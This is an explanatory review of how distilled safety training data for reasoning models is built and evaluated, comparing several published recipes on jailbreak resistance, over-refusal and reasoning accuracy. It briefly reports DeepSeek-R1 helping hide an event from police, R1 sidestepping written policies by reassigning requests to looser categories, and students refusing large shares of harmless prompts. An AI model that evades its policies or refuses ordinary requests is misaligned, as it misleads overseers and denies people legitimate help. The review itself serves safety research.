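# Which pipeline choices make distilled safety data work: teacher, prompt, filter, scale and training

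## How a stronger model is used to write safety training data

Safety data distillation trains a language model on answers that another model wrote, to teach it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The model that writes the answers, usually the stronger of the two, is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers use this method because human demonstrations of safe behavior are expensive and older safety datasets contain short answers without reasoning.

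That second reason matters for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning (the reasoning trace) before the final answer. Most of the recent work concerns these models. The usual teacher is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. R1 shows its traces, whereas OpenAI's o-series models hide theirs, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFECHAIN*. A student can hardly learn to imitate hidden traces. The usual students are smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

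### One request through the pipeline

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes one of its training examples in full. In it, a user asks for help finding out where witnesses live or work, to harass or threaten them.

Such requests come from public collections, some written by people and some by models. The collections overlap heavily, so developers remove near-copies, and careful ones also remove requests too similar to their test questions. Some developers then wrap the plain requests in jailbreak templates, typically role-plays, which are meant to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

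The teacher answers next, but R1 does not reliably refuse harmful requests without further instructions. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give it a request for help in hiding a large event from the police. R1's trace mentions the legal and ethical problem, but R1 still recommends encrypted messaging and invitation-only platforms. Developers therefore add a generation prompt, which tells the teacher how to treat risky requests. For the witness request, Wang and colleagues put a written policy on harassment into that prompt. In its trace, R1 applies the policy's first section, which rules out help with threatening people, and decides against offering any other information. It then apologizes, refuses and adds a sentence on respecting other people's privacy.

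A filter then checks each response and removes the ones that fail. The filter may be a safety classifier, which is a model that labels responses safe or unsafe, or a general model that grades each response against a list of criteria.

A student model trained only on refusals tends to refuse too much, so most recipes mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite their harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure. For example, the witness request might become a question about how courts keep witnesses safe.

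Before fine-tuning, the developers remove the generation prompt, which contains the policy, from every example. The student learns to produce the teacher's reasoning trace and refusal from the request alone. The developers then test it on requests it was not trained on, as well as harmless prompts and math or coding problems.

### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the student assigns to a given text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, write the objective for safety training in its standard form, as a negative log-likelihood:

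$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $z$ the reasoning trace and $y$ the final answer. The student $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes exactly this trace and answer given the request. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means the student is more likely to write the teacher's text.

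Everything particular to distillation sits inside $\mathcal{D}$, which one can spell out like this:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x,z,y) : (z,y)\sim \pi_T(\cdot\mid g,x),\; F(x,z,y)=1\}$$

The teacher $\pi_T$ writes $z$ and $y$ from the request and the generation prompt $g$. The filter $F$ returns 1 for an example that passes and 0 for one that fails. The student is trained without $g$ in its input, so it learns to act on an instruction it never receives. In the witness example, it even cites a section of a policy that is not in its input.

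A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole response is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(w_t\mid x,w_{<t})$$

The tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are those of the trace followed by those of the answer, and $w_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. The request contributes no terms. In the witness example, the trace is about five times as long as the refusal, so most of the training signal concerns how to reason about the request rather than how to word the refusal.

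The objective does not measure safety, so a trace that wavers for a paragraph before refusing counts as much as one that refuses directly, provided both pass $F$. The student also never trains on its own mistakes, because the teacher writes every example. In reinforcement learning (RL), which often follows SFT, the student writes its own answers and a reward score rates them. With SFT alone, the quality of the result depends on the requests, the teacher's responses, the filter and how the student trains.

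### Why reasoning models needed safety training again

Many reasoning models are built from chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and training for reasoning can undo part of that safety behavior. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. On 1,000 harmful test requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. It was 29.5% for LIMO, a reasoning model built from the same chat model with different reasoning data, so the size of the increase depends on the data.

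In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) made an even closer comparison by testing the same weights, Qwen3-8B, with and without a reasoning trace. On requests involving deception, the model's safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 without the trace and 0.71 with it.

Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model gave safe responses to 95.5% of one set of harmful requests, while DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size did so for 36.1%. According to the list of models in Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek built its 7B model on a mathematics version of Qwen, not on the chat model. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that training removed refusals, because the model may never have had them.

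R1 itself is a less extreme case than the small models distilled from it. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o from May 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), however, gives some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.

Safety training can restore the refusals, but it sometimes lowers reasoning accuracy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. With long reasoning traces from the SafeChain dataset, harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8%, and average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3%. With a fixed short thought followed by a flat refusal, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%. The chat model scored 40.8% before any reasoning training, so in this run the safety data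 removed the whole gain from that training.

Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. The name adapts an older one, "alignment tax", which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give it a formal definition:

$$\mathcal{T}_r(\theta;\theta_0)=\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

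Here $\mathcal{J}_r$ is average performance on harmless reasoning tasks, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the model's parameters before and after safety training. In the experiment above, the tax is 7.1 points for the SafeChain data and 30.9 for the flat refusals.

Sources disagree on whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as inevitable, but the measurements do not support that. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek's 7B model on about a thousand distilled examples and found average reasoning accuracy of 58.9% afterwards, against 58.4% before. The 8B Llama-based student lost 5.3 points on the same data. Sun and colleagues target the tax with an RL method that compares the parameter updates for safety and reasoning, then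 removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For plain SFT, the tax seems to vary with the recipe and the student, so any claim to have avoided it needs a measurement.

### From written principles to distilled reasoning

Using a model to write safety training data from written rules predates reasoning models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes answers against a list of human-written principles, and the results replace human-labeled safety examples as training data. The model being trained learns from these results, not from the text of the principles.

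OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) changed this last point. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related conversation, it put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), let the model reason and answer, and then removed the policy from the saved conversation. A reward model with access to the policies filtered the results. SFT on the remaining examples taught the model what the policies contain and how to reason from them. OpenAI then ran RL with the same reward model. It reported that o1, which it aligned this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts.

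Deliberative alignment did not use a stronger teacher. The model that generated the training data was of the same kind as the model trained on it, and its only advantage was having the policy in its prompt. The open recipes that followed in early 2025, including SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, took their answers from R1 or its largest distilled version and trained smaller models on them. They also dropped the RL stage because, according to Wang and colleagues, deliberative alignment relied on proprietary data and an expensive combination of SFT and RL. They kept the SFT stage, which a university group can afford. Wang and colleagues trained an 8B model in 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

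### Three outcomes and the tests for them

Every recipe trades off safety, over-refusal and reasoning accuracy. Papers report safety as a safety rate, the share of harmful requests that get a safe response, or as an attack success rate (ASR), the share that get an unsafe one. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Papers measure reasoning accuracy on standard problem sets such as MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

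Reporting only how often a model refuses harmful prompts can be misleading, because a model that refuses every prompt would score perfectly. The 7B version of RealSafe-R1 fully refused 98% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, but also 88.8% of the harmless ones.

The same few request sets and attacks recur throughout the literature. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak.

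| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests that the major providers forbid, with a scorer that rates how much useful help a response gives |
| WildJailbreak | A large set of model-written prompts, harmful and harmless, many of them disguised with tactics from real user conversations |
| HarmBench | Human-written harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and copyright violation |
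| AdvBench | 520 model-written harmful requests; Zhang, Loye and colleagues use a 50-question subset without repeats |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful, and 200 harmful ones |
| PAIR | An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request in light of the target's replies |
| PAP | An attack that automatically rephrases a harmful request as a persuasive appeal |

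Several of these sets also supply training requests. SafeChain draws on WildJailbreak, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues train on HarmBench questions.

### Which part earned the gain

When a fine-tuned student scores better on these tests, the improvement is a result of the whole pipeline. Attributing it to the teacher, the prompt or the filter requires an experiment that changes only that part.

Jiang and colleagues trained the same 7B student on two datasets with the same requests. DeepSeek's 70B reasoning model wrote reasoning traces and answers for one dataset, and GPT-3.5 wrote answers without traces for the other. The student trained on GPT-3.5's answers had a much higher safety rate on StrongREJECT (95.2% against 53.4%) but much lower accuracy on LiveCodeBench (14.5% against 39.6%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety to GPT-3.5's strict moderation and the preserved coding skill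 to the reasoning traces. Both explanations are plausible, but the datasets differed in both the teacher and the presence of traces, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Comparisons between published datasets are even harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues trained the same student model on each of three safety datasets and ran the same tests each time. Only STAR-1 gave consistent safety gains. Looser filtering may have held SafeChain back, as they suggest, but SafeChain also had a different teacher, used no safety policies and was about forty times the size of STAR-1.

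Zhang, Loye and colleagues come much closer to isolating the effect of one pipeline choice. They kept the teacher (R1), student, filter and number of examples fixed, and changed the generation prompt from R1's default to one that demands an immediate refusal of harmful requests. On the 7B student, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 54% to 12%. Most of that drop seems to come from the prompt. This is slightly uncertain because changing the prompt also changes which answers pass the filter, so the two training sets may cover different requests.

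## Four similar recipes and how they differ

Few comparisons in this field are that tightly controlled. More often, researchers compare their own recipe with someone else's and then name the design choice they believe made theirs better. Four recipes recur in these comparisons, namely SafeChain, RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and the dataset that Zhang, Loye and colleagues call Improved CoT (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace). All four follow the same basic pipeline but differ in the details of nearly every step.

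| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | Improved CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of requests | 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts | PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k | 40,961 requests from 18 public collections | 200 HarmBench questions in 20 jailbreak templates |
| Teacher | DeepSeek's 70B distilled model | R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Generation prompt | None described | Refuse clearly when the risk is apparent | Apply and cite the written policy for this type of request | Refuse at once, in trace and answer, whatever the framing |
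| Filter | Llama-Guard must pass all five answers to a request | Answer must contain an explicit refusal | GPT-4o must give 10 out of 10 on three criteria | ReasoningShield must label the response safe |
| Examples | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Harmless examples | 22,112 | None | None (up to 915 in a variant) | 100, from XSTest |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 | 5 | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | Not stated for the main runs |
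| Batch size | 8 (2 on each of 4 GPUs) | 128 | 128 | 48 |

An epoch is one pass through the training set. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the student's parameters, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute each update.

### Making the data

For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues sampled 12,500 prompts from each of four WildJailbreak categories: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless. The 70B teacher wrote five responses to every prompt, apparently without any instruction about safety. If all five passed Llama-Guard, one was picked at random for the dataset. This rule removes the prompts that the teacher handles unreliably, which may be the ones a student could learn the most from. The final set contains 17,888 of the 25,000 harmful prompts and 22,112 of the 25,000 harmless ones.

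Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained RealSafe-R1 only on responses to requests that a model should refuse. They instructed R1 to look for illegal or unethical risks while thinking, to refuse with words like "sorry" if the risks were very apparent, and otherwise to do what the user asked. After they removed every response without an explicit refusal, 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts remained. They had considered using written policies, as in deliberative alignment, but found that R1 sometimes avoided the restrictions by assigning a request to a less restrictive category, so they used one simple instruction and chose requests with clearly unacceptable intent.

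STAR-1 does use written policies. Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful requests, removed near-duplicates, and had GPT-4o sort the remaining 40,961 into eight categories such as self-harm and privacy. Each category has a short policy with an objective and a few rules. R1 received the relevant policy and had to cite the parts that applied, then decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply. They also instructed R1 to treat the policy as its own memory rather than as input from the user, which makes the reasoning traces less odd once the policy is removed.

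GPT-4o then scored every response from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy rules and soundness of reasoning. About 6% of the responses (2,368) got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from over-represented sources and categories. A filter this strict could plausibly remove many of the responses in which R1 reasons its way around a policy, so the two groups' experiences with policies don't necessarily conflict.

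Improved CoT extends the RealSafe instruction. Zhang, Loye and colleagues thought that the original instruction made R1 aware of risks but did not stop it from wavering, for example over whether to play a character assigned by a jailbreak prompt. Their version forbids harmful information anywhere in the response, including the trace. R1 must refuse immediately, without considering other ways to fulfill the request, even if the user presents it as fiction, and must begin the final answer with "Sorry". They ran this prompt on 4,000 requests (200 questions in 20 templates each), filtered the responses with ReasoningShield, a classifier that judges traces as well as answers, and drew 1,000 at random from those that passed. These examples cover at most 200 different questions, so each question appears in at least five templates on average. STAR-1 has the same number of harmful examples but no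 near-copies among them.

The amount of training varies even more than the size of the datasets. With the published settings, a SafeChain student trains on 80,000 examples (counting repeats), a RealSafe-R1 student on 15,000 and a STAR-1 student on 5,000. These amount to roughly 10,000, 117 and 40 parameter updates, respectively. Training can therefore move two students different distances from the original model, whatever the examples contain.

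### STAR-1 against SafeChain

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models on STAR-1, on 1,000 random SafeChain examples and on all 40,000. They also made a second set of 1,000 from their own pool, with a mediocre average score of 7.7. Two of their four tests are new here: JBB-Behaviors, with 100 requests for misuse, and a selection of 370 toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These are the safety rates for the 7B student, in percent:

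| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB-Behaviors | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 37.0 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.8 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 63.6 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 64.9 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1 pool, medium scores | 93.3 | 92.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 93.3 |

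Averaged over both students, STAR-1 beat the 1,000 SafeChain examples by 25.2 points. Wang and colleagues credit the "fine-grained, policy-grounded reasoning process", since SafeChain's traces do not cite policies. That may well be part of the answer, but the two sets of 1,000 also differ in these ways:

- R1 wrote STAR-1, and the 70B distilled model wrote SafeChain. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 responded safely to 84.7% of StrongREJECT requests and the 70B model to 55.3%, so R1 would probably have written firmer refusals even without a policy.
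- STAR-1's requests come from 18 collections, balanced by source and topic. SafeChain's come from WildJailbreak alone, and about half of them are disguised.
- All 1,000 STAR-1 requests are harmful. A random 1,000 from SafeChain contains about 447 harmful ones.
- GPT-4o had to give a STAR-1 response full marks, while SafeChain's filter asked only whether Llama-Guard considered the responses safe.
- SafeChain lost every request on which its teacher slipped even once in five attempts. STAR-1 needed only one good response per request.
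- Wang and colleagues describe the training settings for STAR-1 but do not give separate ones for the SafeChain runs.

A shortage of harmful examples can't be the main reason SafeChain trails STAR-1, because the full SafeChain set has nearly 18,000 of them and still finished 20.9 points behind. A high proportion of harmless examples could still matter, since it shows the student far more compliance than refusal. The scoring probably did not hurt SafeChain, because Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard as the judge, the same classifier that selected SafeChain's answers.

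The medium-scoring set is the closest thing to a control. It shares STAR-1's teacher, policies and pool of requests, but students trained on it were 11.9 points less safe on average. Changing only the selection therefore removes nearly half of STAR-1's 25.2-point advantage over SafeChain. The remaining 13.4 points reflect all the other differences between the medium set and SafeChain, including the teacher, the requests and the absence of harmless examples.

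The policies may account for some of the 11.9 points credited to the filter, as well as a share of the rest. GPT-4o's second criterion requires traces to use the specific content of the relevant rules for top marks; a response that only named the right policy could score 4 or 5. Selecting for high scores therefore favors policy-based reasoning as well as safe answers.

The individual tests give another reason for doubt. The medium set's advantage over 1,000 SafeChain examples comes mostly from StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, which consist of direct harmful requests. On WildChat, the medium set did slightly worse than SafeChain with both students, and with the 1.5B student it also did worse on WildJailbreak (70.4% against 74.8%). If reasoning from policies taught the students a general skill, it should help somewhat on real conversations too. A simpler explanation is that STAR-1's pool contains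 more requests like those in StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, while SafeChain's prompts are closer to those in WildChat and WildJailbreak. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Training settings could also account for several points of the difference in safety rates. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on the same 40,000 examples. Jiang's group measured safety rates of 53.4% on StrongREJECT and 61.2% on WildJailbreak, while Wang's group measured 64.9% and 69.2%. The two groups' figures for the untrained 7B model are almost identical, which suggests that the gap arose in training. This isn't proof, because their test setups must differ in some way. One paper reports a StrongREJECT safety rate of 50.5% for the untrained 32B model and the other reports 74.1%, although both groups used Llama-Guard and always took the model's most likely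 next token.

A test of whether the policies helped would need to have R1 answer the same requests with and without them, filter the answers without rewarding citations, and train students on equal numbers of examples for the same requests. Wang and colleagues' comparison does show that STAR-1, as a finished dataset, made these two students refuse harmful requests far more often than SafeChain did. Training on forty times as much SafeChain data still led to fewer refusals than training on STAR-1. The comparison between high-scoring and medium-scoring examples is also good evidence that selecting by score helped, whatever the score measures.

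The comparison leaves out over-refusal, on which SafeChain does very well. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested an 8B SafeChain model against their own 8B RealSafe-R1:

| 8B model | Harmfulness under PAIR (0 to 1) | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 0.71 | 24.5% | 6.8% |
| SafeChain | 0.68 | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 35.6% |

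The SafeChain model was barely safer on these tests than the model it started from, and it refused fewer harmless prompts. RealSafe-R1 was much safer but refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain in safety to their alignment strategy and suspect that the lack of harmless training data causes the excess refusals. Both explanations fit the results, but their dataset also has a different teacher, an instruction to refuse and a filter that keeps only refusals. Any of these could also make a student safer and more likely to refuse harmless prompts. STAR-1 does better than SafeChain on harmful requests, but it also lacks harmless examples, so it probably increases over-refusal somewhat too.

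### Improved CoT against STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared their own models with the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models. All models of a given size started from the same DeepSeek model, so at least the student is constant. The researchers measured attack success rates on 50 AdvBench questions, asked plainly and then under the PAP and PAIR attacks.

| Model | Plain | PAP | PAIR | Average ASR | Over-refusal |
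|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, 7B | 0% | 14% | 42% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1, 7B | 0% | 2% | 8% | 3.3% | 36.0% |
| Improved CoT, 7B | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| STAR-1, 32B | 0% | 12% | 46% | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe-R1, 32B | 0% | 4% | 12% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| Improved CoT, 32B | 0% | 2% | 8% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

Average reasoning accuracy was nearly the same for the three 7B models (58.3% to 58.9%). At 32B, Improved CoT scored 73.4%, RealSafe-R1 72.3% and STAR-1 70.6%. Zhang, Loye and colleagues conclude that their models match RealSafe-R1's safety with a fifteenth of the safety examples, and that their 7B model refuses far fewer harmless requests than RealSafe-R1 or STAR-1. This fairly describes the table, but it is little evidence of which part of the recipe produced the results.

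The difference in attack success between Improved CoT and RealSafe-R1 is too small to interpret. Testing 50 questions under three conditions gives 150 attempts, so 6.7% is 10 successful attacks and 3.3% is 5, and the order reverses at 32B. STAR-1 does worse by a much clearer margin. At 7B, PAIR succeeded on 21 of the 50 questions against STAR-1 and on 6 against Improved CoT, and the gap is slightly larger at 32B.

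That deficit appears only with disguised requests. When the researchers asked the questions plainly, neither STAR-1 model gave an unsafe response, while the 7B Improved CoT model gave two. STAR-1's training data may have helped it with the plain questions, because two of its 18 sources took material from AdvBench. Wang and colleagues removed training requests that resembled their own test questions, but those questions did not include AdvBench.

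Improved CoT and RealSafe-R1 gave their students more practice at refusing disguised requests than STAR-1 did, which is an advantage on a test made up largely of such requests. Every harmful example in Improved CoT is a question inside a jailbreak template, and a third of RealSafe-R1's examples are jailbreak prompts. STAR-1's pool also contained disguised requests, but the final selection balanced topics and sources, not disguises. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the training questions come from HarmBench rather than AdvBench, and PAIR and PAP generate new disguises instead of reusing the 20 templates.

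Jailbreak templates are not enough on their own, however. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student on the same templated requests with R1's default answers, the average attack success rate was 38.0%, about twice STAR-1's. The templates seem to help only if the teacher answers the requests firmly, which would be an interaction between the two choices. Measuring that interaction would require a version of STAR-1 with templated requests, which the comparison does not include.

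RealSafe-R1's results are just as hard to attribute to a single choice. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also used the RealSafe instruction in their own pipeline, with R1 as the teacher, 1,000 harmful examples and the 100 harmless ones. The resulting 7B student had an attack success rate of 14.7% and an over-refusal rate of 5.3%, compared with 3.3% and 36.0% for the released RealSafe-R1 model. Both pipelines used the same teacher and instruction, so the large difference must come from the requests, filter, amounts of data or training settings.

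### The XSTest overlap

The over-refusal column has a more serious problem. Improved CoT's harmless training examples are 100 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, and it measures over-refusal on the other 150. The student hasn't seen the test prompts, but it has been trained on helpful answers to similar ones. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 had no harmless training examples.

An earlier version of the same study gives a rough idea of how much the overlap matters. In that version, Zhang, Loye and colleagues mixed in 4,000 math problems instead of the XSTest prompts, and the Improved CoT students refused 13.6% of harmless XSTest prompts at 7B and 15.2% at 32B. After the switch to XSTest prompts, the rates were about half as high, at 6.7% and 7.3%. In the later version, the researchers also replaced Llama-Guard with ReasoningShield as the filter and used fewer test prompts, so the overlap may not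 explain the whole drop.

Even an over-refusal rate of 13.6% is far below the 34.0% and 36.0% of the rival 7B models, so overlap with the test is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The harmless prompts in the training data probably explain much of the rest. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out all 100 of them, over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%, higher than for either rival. Wang and colleagues had already made a STAR-1 variant with up to 915 harmless examples, which reduces over-refusal but makes the model slightly less safe. The comparison uses the version without them. Student size matters too, as Improved CoT's lead over STAR-1 shrinks from 27 points to 5 at 32B.

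The three models may not have been tested on the same prompts. Zhang, Loye and colleagues report testing over-refusal on 150 prompts. Improved CoT's 6.7% fits that, since it is 10 refusals out of 150 and can't come from 250 prompts. But the 12.4% for the 32B STAR-1 model is 31 refusals out of 250 and can't come from 150 prompts, so they apparently tested at least one rival on the full set of 250. This probably changes the rates only modestly, but it makes small differences, such as the one at 32B, unreliable.

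The 7B figure for RealSafe-R1 is uncertain for a different reason. Its developers reported the 88.8% mentioned earlier, not 36.0%, although the two groups' figures for the 32B model are close (18.8% and 16.0%). The 7B model refuses too much by either figure. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a model trained on about 1,000 harmful examples and a few harmless ones can resist these attacks about as well as RealSafe-R1 while refusing far fewer XSTest prompts at 7B. Finding out whether Improved CoT is also better at recognizing harmless requests in general would require testing all three models on prompts from a collection that none of them had trained on.

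## The model that writes the answers

All four recipes take their answers from R1 or a model distilled from it, so comparing them shows little about how much the choice of teacher matters. Several other experiments change the teacher, either by swapping one outside model for another or by having the student write its own training answers.

### Swapping one outside teacher for another

The largest swap is the one in which Jiang and colleagues replaced the 70B model's responses in SafeChain with GPT-3.5's answers, which have no reasoning traces. It affected DeepSeek's 8B model in much the same way as the 7B model. The figures are in percent:

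| Student and source of answers | StrongREJECT safety rate | WildJailbreak safety rate | MATH-500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no safety training | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| 7B, 70B model | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 63.4 | 39.6 |
| 8B, no safety training | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 45.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 17.4 |
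| 8B, 70B model | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 54.9 | 40.5 |

The students' high safety rates may come from learning to reason less rather than from GPT-3.5's strict moderation. In a separate test without training, Jiang and colleagues made the original 7B model skip its reasoning by starting each response with an empty trace. Its safety rate rose to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and 89.2% on WildJailbreak. Since this improvement required no teacher, the missing traces could account for most of GPT-3.5's apparent contribution.

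The coding results support the same conclusion. Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered the 7B student's score on LiveCodeBench's competition problems, but it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, almost as much as training on the 70B model's responses did. If the student had learned bad programming habits from GPT-3.5, it would probably have done poorly on both. Competition problems depend more on long reasoning, and the GPT-3.5 data contains none. A third dataset, with the 70B model's final answers but no reasoning traces, would have shown how much of the difference comes from the teacher.

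Zhang, Loye and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of two teachers, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both wrote short traces and answers for the same pool of requests, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same 7B student on 1,000 filtered responses from each. The average attack success rate was 7.3% with GPT-4o and 14.7% with Claude. The researchers say the choice of teacher can "slightly influence" the results, since both students were far safer than one trained on R1's default answers (38.0%).

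Attacks succeeded 11 times out of 150 against GPT-4o's student and 22 times against Claude's. These counts are small, but a doubled success rate is hard to call slight. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from questions asked plainly, where the count rose from 2 to 10 out of 50. Claude's student also refused fewer harmless prompts (8.0% against 12.0%), so GPT-4o's answers may simply have taught its student to refuse more often. The two students barely differed in reasoning accuracy. Replacing R1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the attack success rate by a similar amount, but whether the rate rose or fell depended on the generation prompt.

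These swaps don't show what makes a good teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested two obvious possibilities, the teacher's size and its own safety, using seven teachers and six students. The teachers were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from DeepSeek's distilled series, and the students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Each teacher, with the relevant policies in its prompt, answered requests from STAR-1's full pool of about 41,000, and a filter then removed unsafe responses.

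Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer. Some larger teachers did worse than smaller ones with particular students, even when teacher and student came from the same base model. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove these differences. The filter may partly explain why larger teachers had no reliable advantage, because removing unsafe responses removes most of the mistakes that made smaller teachers look worse.

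Teacher size had a clearer effect on general ability, which Pathmanathan and Huang measured with grade-school math problems and part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The 14B Qwen chat model lost 48% to 57% of its performance after training on responses from DeepSeek's 1.5B model. A filter that checks only safety can keep poorly reasoned responses, and a stronger student can apparently learn to reason poorly from them.

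The study also found that the students' old behavior persisted after distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had first produced an unsafe response, more than half of the samples were safe. The trained student's token probabilities were closer to the original model's on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The researchers therefore tried sampling eight responses and keeping the one whose internal representation was least similar to the original model's. Averaged over all pairs of teacher and student, this method reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also somewhat reduced general ability.

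They conclude that the unsafe responses come from the original model. That may be right, but the similarity between those responses and the original model's has a simpler explanation. If training mostly teaches refusals, any compliant answer will look more like the original model's than a refusal would, whatever causes the student to comply.

### A safe teacher with less safe students

A teacher model's own safety can be a poor predictor of how safe its students will be. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use OpenAI's o1-mini to teach refusals in many languages. On MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe responses to only 3.1%. The researchers trained three student models on its answers to 28,190 prompts from XSafety, another ten-language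 set.

The setup was simpler than the R1 recipes. The researchers used o1-mini's ordinary answers, with no generation prompt about safety and apparently no filter. The answers came without reasoning traces, which o1-mini hides. The students trained for two epochs with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. GPT-4o then labeled each response to MultiJail as safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means unintelligible or irrelevant. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, in percent:

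| Student | Before training | Main run | Average over repeated runs | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

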